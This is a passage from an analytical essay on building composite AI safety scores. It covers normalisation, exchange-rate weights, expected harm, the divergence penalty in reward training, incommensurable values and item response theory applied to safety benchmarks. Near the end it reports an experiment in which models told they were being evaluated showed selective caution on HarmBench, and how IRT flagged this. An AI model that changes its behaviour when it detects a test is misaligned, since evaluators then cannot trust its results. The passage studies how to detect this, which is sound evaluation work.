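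The effect on models A and B is large. A refuses 0.95 of harmful requests and holds out for 2.0 hours, while B refuses 0.80 and holds out for 2.1 hours. Suppose the evaluator also tests a third model, either C, which refuses 0.50 and holds out for 2.0 hours, or D, which refuses 0.80 and holds out for 6.0 hours. The evaluator weights refusals and time equally.

| | Refusal rate, rescaled | Time, rescaled | Score |
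| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, tested with C | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Model B, tested with C | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Model A, tested with D | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Model B, tested with D | 0.00 | 0.025 | 0.01 |

B scores well above A when the third model is C and well below A when it is D, although A and B don't change. With C, the longest and shortest times are only six minutes apart. Min-max scaling spreads those six minutes over the whole scale, so they count as much as the 45 percentage points between the best and worst refusal rates. With D, the scale covers four hours, so six minutes count only as much as about 0.4 percentage points of refusals.

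As before, one can write the score as the refusal rate plus *w* times the time. Min-max scaling sets *w* to the range of refusal rates divided by the range of times, which is 0.45 ÷ 0.1 = 4.5 per hour with C as the third model and 0.15 ÷ 4 = 0.0375 per hour with D. Replacing C with D therefore changes this hidden weight by a factor of 120, while switching from hours to minutes in the original sum changed it by a factor of only 60.

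Z-scores reverse the order in the same way, because a new model changes the mean and standard deviation. Comparisons over time have the same problem. The JRC warns that when new data change the highest or lowest value, the builder has to recalculate all the old scores to keep them comparable.

### Fixed ranges are weights too

Supporters of normalisation have a good reply, which is to fix the ends of the scale in advance, preferably for reasons unrelated to the models being tested. C and D would then not affect the scores of A and B. But the evaluator still has to choose the range, and that choice acts as a weight. Dividing the times by a cap of eight hours amounts to measuring them in working days, and gives A 0.60 and B 0.53. If the evaluator instead gives no credit for the first two hours and full credit at two and a half hours, A gets 0.475 and B gets 0.50.

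Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues studied this effect in published indices of countries in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*. A narrower range has the same effect as a larger weight, which they illustrate with two emitters of carbon dioxide, one at 3 tons and one at 8. If 8 tons scores 0, 3 tons scores 100, and emissions have a weight of 0.25, the emitters' total scores differ by 25 points. If a full score instead requires zero emissions, their emissions scores differ by only 62.5 points, and the weight has to rise to 0.40 to keep the 25-point difference in the total.

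The Environmental Performance Index ranks 180 countries on 40 indicators. One of these, on the state of natural habitats, can in theory range from 0 to 1, but countries' actual values lie between 0.252 and 0.786. When Kelemen and colleagues replaced the theoretical limits with the actual ones, the indicator's effective weight nearly doubled, and some countries rose or fell by as many as four places in the overall ranking. The index chooses its limits differently for different indicators, using the values of the best and worst countries for some, and percentiles, theoretical values or global targets for others.

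They also examined the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index, which scores EU countries on 33 indicators. For the share of companies using AI, a country needed 75 per cent to get a full score, and the highest share was Denmark's, at 24 per cent. Lowering the maximum to 39 per cent moved Denmark past Finland into first place overall and swapped two other pairs of countries. The choice of 39 was arbitrary, apart from leaving room for growth, so this doesn't show that the original ranking was wrong. But readers couldn't have told from the published weights alone that first place depended on the 75 per cent maximum. Kelemen and colleagues list 17 indices with limits of this kind, including the Human Development Index.

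The same thing happens in aiXamine, even though all its scores have the same theoretical range. Among the 20 highest-ranked models, scores for resisting jailbreaks run from 47.4 to 99.5 out of 100, while scores for coping with unusual styles and typing errors run only from 82.4 to 91.6. The overall score is a plain mean of the nine groups, so jailbreak scores have far more influence on the ranking. GPT-5 comes first with 81.8 and Gemini 3 second with 80.6. If each group's scores are rescaled by the range of these 20 models, Gemini 3 leads by 75.1 to 74.3, mainly because GPT-5's 20-point lead on jailbreaks counts for less. Neither ranking is obviously right, because a wide spread may mean that models really differ more on jailbreaks, or just that the jailbreak tests are harder.

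In SecLens, some of the caps are so far from the data that their measures barely distinguish between models. One measure divides a model's accuracy, expressed as a correlation with the truth, by the total cost of the run in dollars. The cap is 100, but the highest value in the results is 0.042, for GPT-5.4, so every model gets almost 0. The measure has 8 of the 65 weight points that apply to the chief AI officer's score when models work without tools. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on that score at 67.0. With a cap of 0.05, they would get 0.84 and 0.08 on this measure, and GPT-5.4 would lead by about 9 points on the officer's score. Halder and colleagues may have set the cap for the cost of one task rather than all 406, but readers can't detect the problem from the final scores.

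A cap can also be too low. When models can use tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about $0.89 per task and Gemini 3.1 Pro about $1.58. Both exceed the $0.50 cap, so both score 0 for cost.

### Air pollution

Some reference points have much better reasons behind them than these caps. The best example is the air-pollution index that reduced carbon monoxide from over half of American pollution by mass to just over 2 per cent. The index is called Pindex, and the San Francisco Bay Area began using it in the 1960s. With *e* for a pollutant's mass and *τ* for its tolerance level, the formula is:

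Pindex = *e*₁/*τ*₁ + *e*₂/*τ*₂ + … + *e*ₙ/*τ*ₙ

The health-based level for carbon monoxide was 7,800 units over 24 hours, compared with 788 for hydrocarbons, 266 for sulphur dioxide and 150 for particles. One unit of particles therefore counts as much as 52 units of carbon monoxide.

Using Pindex also changed the ranking of pollution sources. By mass, transport caused over half of all pollution, and stationary fuel burning, especially in power plants, came second. By Pindex, transport still came first but caused less than half, and stationary fuel burning fell to fourth. A regulator would have good reason to prefer the Pindex results, since people care about the harm pollution does rather than its mass.

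Even so, Roberts and colleagues doubt that the sum is useful. It counts several low levels as heavily as one at the limit, and it ignores how pollutants interact. Sulphur dioxide does more harm when the air contains particles, and hydrocarbons react with nitrogen dioxide in sunlight to form ozone. The tolerance levels also differed from study to study. Some official standards applied to one hour and others to eight, and experts disagreed about how to convert them to the same period.

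The Air Quality Index, which the US Environmental Protection Agency has published since 1976, ties several concentrations of each pollutant to health effects, whereas Pindex uses only one. For example, ozone at 0.055 parts per million and carbon monoxide at 4.5 parts per million both score 51, the bottom of the "moderate" category. At 0.070 and 9.4 parts per million, both score 100, and between these points the score rises linearly with concentration. The agency reports the highest of the five pollutants' scores instead of adding them.

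Using the worst pollutant's value as the index also has a drawback. Roberts and colleagues imagine one policy that leaves a single pollutant at 301 and the other four at 25, and another that leaves all five at 300. The index rates the first policy as worse and puts it in a more serious category, although the one-point difference could easily be measurement error and the second policy looks much more harmful. The means, 80.2 and 300, give a more sensible order here, but a mean has the same problem with several low levels as Pindex does. The maximum and the mean are calculated from the same normalised values, so normalising the values, even carefully, doesn't settle whether to add them.

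### How far fixed reference points help

The supporters' reply answers two of the objections, because a score with fixed reference points on ratio scales depends neither on the units nor on which other models were in the test. Reference points chosen for reasons outside the test are also easier to criticise. Scientists can examine the evidence that particles become harmful at 150 units, but there is no such evidence to examine when the bottom of the scale is just the worst model in the test.

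The reply doesn't show that reaching one reference point is worth as much as reaching another. The Commission took account of official targets when it set the limits in its digital index, which is a reason for choosing 75 per cent over 39. But a target for companies' use of AI only sets a level to reach, and doesn't establish how far better internet connections would make up for missing it. Pindex comes closest to solving this problem, because all its reference points mark the start of harm to health. Even so, one pollutant may do much worse damage at its limit than another.

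Most safety scores are further from a solution than Pindex is. It's hard to name a refusal rate at which harm begins, because that depends on what is requested and by whom. Rescaling helps even less with expert grades. Putting the Future of Life Institute's letter grades on a scale from 0 to 1 would keep the institute's assumption about how far an F is below a D− without making that assumption more plausible.

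Still, the choice of range does no harm if the builder sets the weights with the range in mind. In the carbon dioxide example, a weight of 0.25 on the narrow range is equivalent to 0.40 on the wide one, because the trade-off between quantities depends on each weight divided by its range. For models A and B, equal weights and a cap of eight hours make eight hours of resistance count as much as the difference between refusing nothing and refusing everything. The length of a working day may be a good reason for the eight-hour cap, but it doesn't justify treating those two differences as equal.

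## The view that weights are exchange rates

Decision theorists, who study how people should choose when their aims conflict, would ask whether the evaluator accepts trading eight hours of resistance for the whole range of refusal rates. If not, the weight is wrong. If the evaluator does accept the trade, the sum has a clear meaning, which is to rank models by how well they suit somebody who trades at that rate. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines such a trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another.

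As before, let the score be the refusal rate plus *w* times the time, with *w* in refusal rate per hour. Model B holds out 0.1 hours longer than model A, but its refusal rate is 0.15 lower, so B wins only if

0.1 × *w* > 0.15, or *w* > 1.5 per hour

At 1.5 per hour, 40 extra minutes would make up for a fall in the refusal rate from 1 to 0, so a model that complied with every harmful request would tie with one that refused them all but held out for 40 minutes less. It's hard to imagine anyone accepting this. (It doesn't matter that the number is greater than 1, since the same rate is 0.025 per minute.) So A should rank first, and the evaluator can know this without choosing an exact rate.

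This also gives the evaluator a way to answer Temple's demand for a conversion rate, at least for one decision at a time.

### Weights and importance

Many people who build composite scores instead give the largest weights to the components they think matter most, as an OECD document from 2003 recommended. Munda and Nardo (2005) argue in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that this is a mistake whenever the components are then added.

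To prove this, they suppose that a country's index is *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ and that the country loses one unit of *x*₁. The index falls by *w*₁. To restore it, the country needs an extra amount *S* of *x*₂ such that *w*₂*S* = *w*₁, so *S* = *w*₁/*w*₂. The ratio of the two weights is therefore the rate at which one component can replace the other without changing the index, and it is the same for every country.

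Suppose somebody building a sustainability index decides that 100 million euros of GDP make up for a one-percentage-point fall in the share of species under protection. The table shows this trade for a country of a million people, with GDP measured in four ways.

| How the index measures GDP | GDP that makes up for one point of protected species |
| --- | --- |
| Total, in euros | 100,000,000 |
| Per person, in euros | 100 |
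| Total, as a share of the highest country's | 0.001 |
| Per person, as a share of the highest country's | 0.003125 |

The weight on GDP has to change from row to row to keep the trade the same, even in the last two rows, where GDP is already normalised. Somebody who thinks species are more important than GDP presumably thinks so in all four rows, so importance can't determine the weight. Switching to GDP per person also changes more than the unit. In a country of five million people, 100 million euros is only 20 euros each, so an index that uses 100 euros per person implies a different trade there.

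Munda and Nardo say the only sound way to find the weights of a sum is to ask directly about trade-offs. For example, the evaluator could ask how long a model with a refusal rate of 0.80 would have to hold out to be as good as a model with a refusal rate of 0.95 that holds out for 2 hours. If the answer is 5 hours, then the 3 extra hours make up for a refusal rate that is 0.15 lower, so *w* is 0.05 per hour. With this weight, model A scores 1.05 and model B scores 0.905.

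An index needs one fewer answer than it has components, as with Temple's conversion rates, so the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, which has six components, would need five.

Questions like this are much harder than asking what is important, and Munda and Nardo think this is the main reason people avoid them. The method also requires interval or ratio scales and results that are known with certainty, and few composite scores have either. Even with good answers, a sum lets enough of one thing make up for any loss of another, so enough clean air could compensate for a lack of drinking water. They conclude that anyone who wants weights to express importance has to combine the components without adding them.

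### When an additive score exists

A constant rate is often unrealistic. An evaluator may care a lot about whether a model holds out for one hour or two, but hardly at all about whether it holds out for 20 or 21. Decision theorists allow for this by putting each result through its own curve before adding:

score = *f*(refusal rate) + *g*(time) + *h*(share of harmless requests answered)

The exchange rate can now vary, but a person's preferences may not fit any sum of this form. The main condition for fitting one is preferential independence. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, calls two attributes preferentially independent of the others if preferences between combinations of the two don't depend on the levels at which the others are held fixed. Suppose an evaluator compares a model that refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and resists attack for 2 hours with one that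 refuses 80 per cent and resists for 5 hours, and prefers the first when both models answer 90 per cent of harmless requests. Independence requires the same preference when both answer only 50 per cent.

Any additive score has this property, because *h* is the same for both models and cancels. The economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1960 that the property is also enough to guarantee an additive score (Debreu, *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, reprinted 2013). *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) restates the theorem, which requires this kind of independence and more than two attributes that make a difference. The curves are then fixed apart from the unit and zero point of the score.

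With only two attributes, independence says little more than that higher refusal rates are better at any given time, and longer times are better at any given refusal rate. A further condition is necessary, named after the mathematician Gerhard Thomsen. Suppose an evaluator makes these two judgements:

- Refusing 0.90 and holding out for 3 hours is as good as refusing 0.85 and holding out for 4.
- Refusing 0.94 and holding out for 3 hours is as good as refusing 0.85 and holding out for 5.

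Under the first judgement, the fourth hour is worth as much as the step from 0.85 to 0.90. Under the second, the fourth and fifth hours together are worth as much as the step from 0.85 to 0.94. If the score is a sum, the fifth hour alone must then be worth as much as the step from 0.90 to 0.94, so a refusal rate of 0.94 with 4 hours must be as good as a refusal rate of 0.90 with 5 hours. If an evaluator disagrees, no additive score can match their preferences, whatever curves it uses.

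In *Measurement*, a review of the field, Narens and Luce (1986) list the other conditions that together guarantee an additive score for two attributes. The evaluator must be able to compare any two combinations, and must do so consistently. A change in one attribute must always be matchable by a change in the other, and no difference may be infinitely larger than another. R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved a theorem of this kind in 1964, with weaker assumptions than Debreu's. Their result mattered to psychologists because it showed that people can measure things on an interval scale using only judgements about trades, without a physical way to add them, such as laying rods end to end.

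Like a Celsius temperature, such a score can't show that A is twice as good as B. The forum post *Terminology suggestion* proposes the term "degrees utility" as a reminder of this.

Some researchers have put the theory into practice. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem asked 20 US Air Force pilots about the safety of landing with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. They derived a formula for each pilot, compared its results with the pilots' own choices on 40 pairs of situations, and judged the agreement satisfactory. Keeney also worked with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to trade shortages against blood expiring. She had no scientific training, but the resulting formula seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well.

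### When risk is a product

Preferential independence can fail in AI safety because a model does harm only if it both complies with a harmful request and is able to fulfil it. Suppose one model never complies with such requests but could fulfil 90 per cent of them if it did, while another complies with 20 per cent and can fulfil 30 per cent of those.

| | Complies | Able to fulfil | Average | Product |
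| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Second model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Higher numbers mean more risk. The average makes the first model look more dangerous, although it fulfils no harmful requests and the second fulfils 6 per cent. The more able model would be more dangerous if both complied with 20 per cent of harmful requests, but ability wouldn't matter if neither ever complied. Whether ability matters therefore depends on the level of compliance, which violates independence.

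This is less of a problem when compliance is above zero, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Narens and Luce point out that this makes a multiplicative score equivalent to an additive one. An evaluator could therefore rank models by log(compliance) + log(ability), but not by the average of the two rates. The logarithm of zero is undefined, but a test can't show that compliance is exactly zero. A model that complies with none of 1,000 requests may still comply with 1,000 of the next million, so its ability still matters, especially if the possible harm is severe.

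There are also cases between a sum and a product. Keeney considers preferences between gambles, where people don't know which result they will get. If preferences between gambles on each of two attributes don't depend on the level of the other, the score must have the form

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)*u*₁*u*₂

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ run from 0 to 1. When the two constants add up to 1, the last term vanishes and the score is a plain weighted sum. Suppose instead that a company has two safeguards, and either one working perfectly gives 0.9 of the benefit of both. Both constants are then 0.9 and the last term is −0.8*u*₁*u*₂, so two perfect safeguards score 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 1. A weighted sum would have to give each safeguard half the credit, which understates how much protection either provides alone.

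### Expected harm as a common unit

If safety results matter because of the harm they predict, one can try to convert them all into harm. Risk managers usually do something similar. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an international standard that defines the level of risk as a combination of the severity and likelihood of consequences. The simplest combination is expected harm, which is the sum, over all kinds of event, of each kind's rate multiplied by its severity.

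Suppose system C (not the model C from the normalisation example) causes 40 minor and 0.2 severe harmful events per million conversations, and system D causes 100 minor and 0.05 severe ones. If one severe event is as bad as *s* minor ones, the expected harm per million conversations, in minor events, is 40 + 0.2*s* for C and 100 + 0.05*s* for D. D is safer if

0.15 × *s* > 60, or *s* > 400

| Minor events as bad as one severe event | System C | System D |
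| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.2 | 100.05 |
| 100 | 60 | 105 |
| 400 | 120 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 150 |

Adding the raw counts is the same as using the first row, where a severe event is no worse than a minor one. To choose between the systems, people only need to decide whether *s* is above 400. They don't need its exact value or a price in dollars. Most people would say *s* is above 400 if a minor event is a rude answer and a severe one is a death, but they might not if the severe event is the leak of one person's address.

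The event rates may be harder to establish than the exchange rate. In 20 million conversations, C would cause about four severe events and D about one. If D happened to cause two, its estimated rate would be 0.1 per million conversations, and the threshold would rise from 400 to 600.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected harm from cyberattacks from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage in US dollars. In a made-up example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed and each success causes $500,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected damage rises to $15 million a year. Multiplying attempts per year by successes per attempt and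 dollars per success gives dollars per year, so researchers can add up several such scenarios, provided they don't count the same attack twice.

Data on harm from AI are scarce, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for most of the numbers. The experts give a range as well as a best guess, and a computer simulation combines the ranges into a distribution of possible totals. The distribution gives the chance that a year's damage will exceed a given dollar amount, which is more useful than an average to someone who fears a catastrophe. A certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected cost, but a company that a $1 billion loss would bankrupt has good reason to treat them differently.

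Dollars also suit cyberattacks better than some other risks. Murray and colleagues want their method to cover biological weapons too, and note that the unit of harm may differ between areas. To add deaths from a pathogen to money lost through hacking, an evaluator would have to decide how many dollars count as much as a death. Using expected harm means that evaluators need fewer exchange rates, but the remaining ones may be the hardest to set.

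### How far AI developers state severity and probability

AI developers rarely give the numbers that an expected-harm calculation needs. Leading companies publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but Murray and colleagues point out that the thresholds in them mostly concern what a model can do, not how much harm it is likely to cause. A July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute gives five developers percentage scores for how clearly they state the risk they will tolerate.

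| How the developer states its tolerance | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least in words | 25 | 50 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| At least as scenarios with numerical probabilities | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| As numerical severity times numerical probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 and found that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way of measuring them. xAI's combined score for setting a tolerance was 57 per cent in July, so this would be a steep fall, though its framework or the scoring may have changed.

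Low scores may be natural in a young field, and Stelling and colleagues allow for this. Aviation has had decades to gather data. American regulators can require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours because engineers have some way to estimate such a rate.

The July table also has exchange rates. It weights setting a tolerance at 35 per cent and putting it into practice at 65 per cent, so a point on the first is worth 0.54 points on the second. Meta scores 24 and 43 on the two parts and xAI scores 57 and 18, so Meta leads by 36 to 31. xAI would lead if a point on the first were worth more than about 0.76 points on the second. A reader who knows this can at least ask which rate makes more sense.

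### Reward and divergence in training

AI developers also set an exchange rate when they train models by reinforcement learning. In a common version, a language model writes answers and a second model, trained on human preferences, gives each answer a number called a reward. If the language model simply maximised reward, it could drift into strange text that happens to exploit the second model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

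objective = average reward − *β* × divergence

The divergence, here in nats, is the average of log(*p*/*p*₀) over the new model's answers, where *p* and *p*₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to an answer. Reward and divergence are different kinds of quantity, so *β* has to be in units of reward per nat.

Suppose one version of a model has an average reward of 2.0 and a divergence of 5 nats, and another has 2.8 and 12 nats. The second gains 0.8 of reward for 7 more nats, so it is better if the penalty per nat is less than about 0.114 of reward.

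| | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nats, *β* = 0.1 per nat | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Bits, *β* = 0.1 per bit | 1.28 | 1.07 |
| Bits, *β* = 0.0693 per bit | 1.50 | 1.60 |

If a programmer switches from nats to bits but leaves *β* at 0.1, the order reverses, because a nat is 1.44 bits and the penalty grows by that factor. Converting *β* as well restores the original scores. Similarly, doubling all the rewards requires doubling *β*, but adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the order, because both versions gain the same amount.

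The best possible model under this objective shows what the rate does. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

*p*₀ × *e*^(reward/*β*)

Dividing reward by reward per nat gives nats, so the exponent has no reward units. If *β* is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer against the other by *e*², or about 7.4. If *β* is 0.2, it multiplies them by about 2.7.

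Few developers would claim that a nat of divergence is bad in itself, as a harmful event is. They usually try several values of *β* and keep one that produces good answers. That seems a reasonable way to justify the chosen value, since people can judge the trained model's answers separately. A safety score's weights are harder to check this way, because there may be no outside result to compare the total with.

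### Values with no exchange rate

This view assumes that people have exchange rates between their values, or could find them by thinking carefully. Allan McCay doubts that they always do. In a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, McCay argues that some choices involve values too different in kind to compare on a single scale, such as justice and efficiency in legal work. This could limit how much legal work AI can take over, and it makes alignment harder, because developers would have to align a system that must choose between outcomes with no shared measure. A reward model cannot represent such incomparability, because it gives each answer a single number, so any two answers are either ranked or tied.

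The lack of an obvious common unit isn't enough to make this case. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the standard book on the trade-off approach, aims to help people trade "incommensurable objectives" by probing what they really want. The philosophical claim is stronger, and Andersson and Hsieh (2025) explain Joseph Raz's well-known argument for it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the careers aren't equally good either.

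In the same way, a hospital may be unable to say whether system C or system D is safer. If they were equally safe, C with 39 minor events instead of 40 would be safer than D, but the hospital may be just as unsure about that. No weighted sum can represent this, because a sum always ranks one system above the other or ties them, and one fewer minor event would break a tie. The hospital fails Narens and Luce's first condition, that it can compare any two combinations.

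Some philosophers think this is only vagueness. Just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, there may be no exact number of minor events that equals a severe one. On this view, one system may still be safer, or the two may tie, but it is indeterminate which. Others think the hospital just doesn't know enough about the systems. Ruth Chang argues instead that two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She thinks this is true of the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, who were creative in very different ways. A sculptor much worse than Michelangelo would clearly be less creative than Mozart, and it would be odd if improving that sculptor a little at a time suddenly made comparison impossible.

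Raz also thought that refusing to trade can be part of valuing something. Most people would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz took this as a sign that part of being capable of such companionship is regarding it as incommensurable with money. Some people feel the same about putting a price on a death. Chang objected that Raz's view makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

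Whoever is right, the hospital still has to choose. If the systems are on a par, it may be reasonable to choose either, and choosing D would not reveal any exchange rate, even that a severe event is at least as bad as 400 minor ones. But the hospital could then replace C with a slightly worse version of D, replace that with a slightly worse version of C, and end up with a worse system than it started with, although each step seemed permissible. Philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid this, most of which involve sticking to a choice once it is made.

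McCay wants AI systems to recognise such cases, and proposes a kind of Turing test for how they handle them. Evaluators can recognise some of them with ordinary arithmetic, by using a range of exchange rates instead of one. Suppose the hospital can say only that a severe event is as bad as somewhere between 100 and 1,000 minor ones. That range contains 400, so it doesn't settle the choice between C and D. But a third system with 30 minor and 0.1 severe events per million conversations would be safer than C at every exchange rate, because it has fewer events of both kinds, and safer than D at every rate below 1,400. The hospital could therefore choose the third system without settling on a single rate.

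## The view that only measures of one trait should be averaged

The hospital choosing between systems C and D needs an exchange rate because minor and severe events are different harms. Averaging two thermometers in the same room requires no exchange rate because both measure the same temperature, and their average is a better estimate of it than either reading alone. Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests of people's abilities and attitudes, apply a similar distinction to test results. In their view, results belong on one scale if a single latent trait drives them all. If several traits do, two models can get the same average for quite different reasons.

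Whether AI safety tests measure a single trait is partly a matter of fact, whereas an exchange rate between their scores depends on somebody's judgement. Researchers have recently begun to check whether the tests meet this single-trait condition.

### The two-parameter model

The usual tool is item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Here the language model is the student, and each prompt is an item that it passes or fails. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a pass is

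*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's level on the trait, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. A model whose level equals the difficulty passes half the time. The discrimination determines how quickly the probability changes around that point. Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 1, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5.

| | Discrimination 2 | Discrimination 0.5 |
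| --- | --- | --- |
| Model with *θ* = 0 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Model with *θ* = 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

The first item separates the two models much better, so it should count for more. Among models that have answered the same items, ranking by estimated *θ* is the same as ranking by a weighted count of passes, with each item's discrimination as its weight. So this view also leads to a weighted sum, but the weights come from how well each item reveals the trait, and nobody has to decide how much the item matters.

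The formula can also compare models that took different tests, provided that some models took both. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1 and items within a test are equally difficult. Model Z passed 80 per cent of the items on an easy test and 40 per cent on a hard one. Its odds of passing an item were 4 to 1 on the easy test and 2 to 3 on the hard one, so switching to the easy test multiplies the odds by six. Model X took only the easy test and passed 70 per cent. Model Y took only the hard test and passed 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. Y's odds on the easy test should therefore be 6 to 1, a pass rate of about 86 per cent, which puts Y ahead of X despite its lower raw score.

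This comparison assumes that both tests measure the same trait. If the easy test measured refusal of harmful requests and the hard one measured truthfulness, we could not use Z's two scores to predict Y's score on the easy test.

The trait has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every *θ* and every *b* leaves all the probabilities the same, and so does doubling them all and halving every *a*. That makes *θ* an interval scale, but only if the form of the curve is fixed. One could replace each *θ* by *e*^*θ*, change the formula to match, and get the same predictions with the models spaced differently. Which differences on the scale count as equal is therefore partly a convention.

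Related models can handle expert grades, where the spacing is a bigger problem. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one to study how nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness. In their model, the log-odds of a rater choosing a grade over the one below it are

comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for that grade

The researchers estimate the thresholds instead of assuming them, and the formula corrects for harsh raters. In principle, the Future of Life Institute could use a similar method to find out how far an F is below a D−, although nine companies and at most seven reviewers don't provide much data. The method can also show that a grading scale doesn't work. For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the estimated thresholds were in no sensible order, even though the language models' ratings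 for violence mostly agreed.

### Eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of 192 language models to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each language model up to eight trait levels. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 language models with complete data, to look for a small number of unobserved variables that could produce the correlations among the eight results.

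One factor explains 47 per cent of the variance and fits badly. Its error on a standard measure of fit is 0.32, when anything under 0.06 counts as close. Two factors explain 69 per cent and three explain 77 per cent. The three factors group the benchmarks as follows:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which test refusals of harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests answers to harmless requests that look harmful |
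| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

The correlation between strictness and truthfulness is 0.01, so how readily a model refuses is almost useless for predicting how truthful it is. Averaging HarmBench with TruthfulQA therefore combines measures of two different traits, unlike averaging the readings of two thermometers, which both measure temperature.

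The exact number of factors is less certain. The usual criteria give different answers, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a robust conclusion. They also warn that their names for the factors are summaries, not validated traits. The third factor looks the weakest. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, much like HarmBench, and its link with Health-ORSC is moderate (0.58). AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching strings of text, which may explain part of the link.

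Unlike an average, a fitted trait predicts which items a model should pass. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout HarmBench or on only some of its items. Selective caution produced strange patterns, such as failing easy items and passing hard ones. The method flagged at least 80 per cent of these runs, at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. It flagged only 35 per cent of the runs in which models were told to be cautious throughout, because a model that is more cautious about everything looks just like a stricter model.

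### When components pull in opposite directions

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so they measure much the same thing. OR-Bench-Hard correlates with them at −0.67 and −0.77, as expected, since a model that refuses more of everything does better on the first two and worse on the third. The mean of the three correlations is −0.18.

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score means refusing many harmless requests, changes the signs of two correlations and raises the mean correlation to 0.78. It also makes the composite much easier to estimate from a few items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to reproduce the full ranking of models from 25 items, chosen one at a time according to each model's earlier answers. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79 for the raw composite and 0.96 for the one with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, the highest of the seven composites they compared.

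By psychometric standards, then, the reversed composite is clearly better. But it is a measure of strictness, and few people want a model to be as strict as possible. Here are two made-up models, with results in per cent:

| | Harmful requests refused, first test | Harmful requests refused, second test | Harmless requests answered | Raw mean | Mean with third test reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
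| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Refuses selectively | 90 | 90 | 80 | 86.7 | 66.7 |

A useless model gets the maximum coherent score. The raw mean ranks the two models sensibly, even though it averages measures of different traits.

The raw mean still rises when a model becomes stricter, because two of its three tests give higher scores for refusing. If a developer makes a model refuse ten percentage points more of all requests, two scores rise by ten points, one falls by ten, and the mean rises by 3.3. With one more test of harmful requests, the mean would rise by 5. Factor analysis can't determine how bad it is to answer a harmful request relative to refusing a harmless one, so whoever combines the scores has to choose a weight, as in Artificial Analysis' refusal-weighted mean.

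The negative correlations also come from these 134 models and need not hold for others. A model that could perfectly tell harmful requests from harmless ones would do well on all three tests. The 134 models apparently differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they draw that distinction. If developers get better at training models to draw it, scores on the same benchmarks could become positively correlated.

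### The HarmBench audit

A single benchmark can also mix traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for one trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, in the results of HELM Safety. Four of HELM Safety's five benchmarks could plausibly measure this trait. On three of those, the average model passes between 92 and 94 per cent of the items, which leaves too little variation to analyse. That left HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67 per cent, 81 models and 398 usable items.

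They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several models to the rest, and measured how well each predicted the hidden ones. Their main measure, log-loss, is the cross-entropy of the predictions, so lower is better. The last column converts it into the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to the hidden responses.

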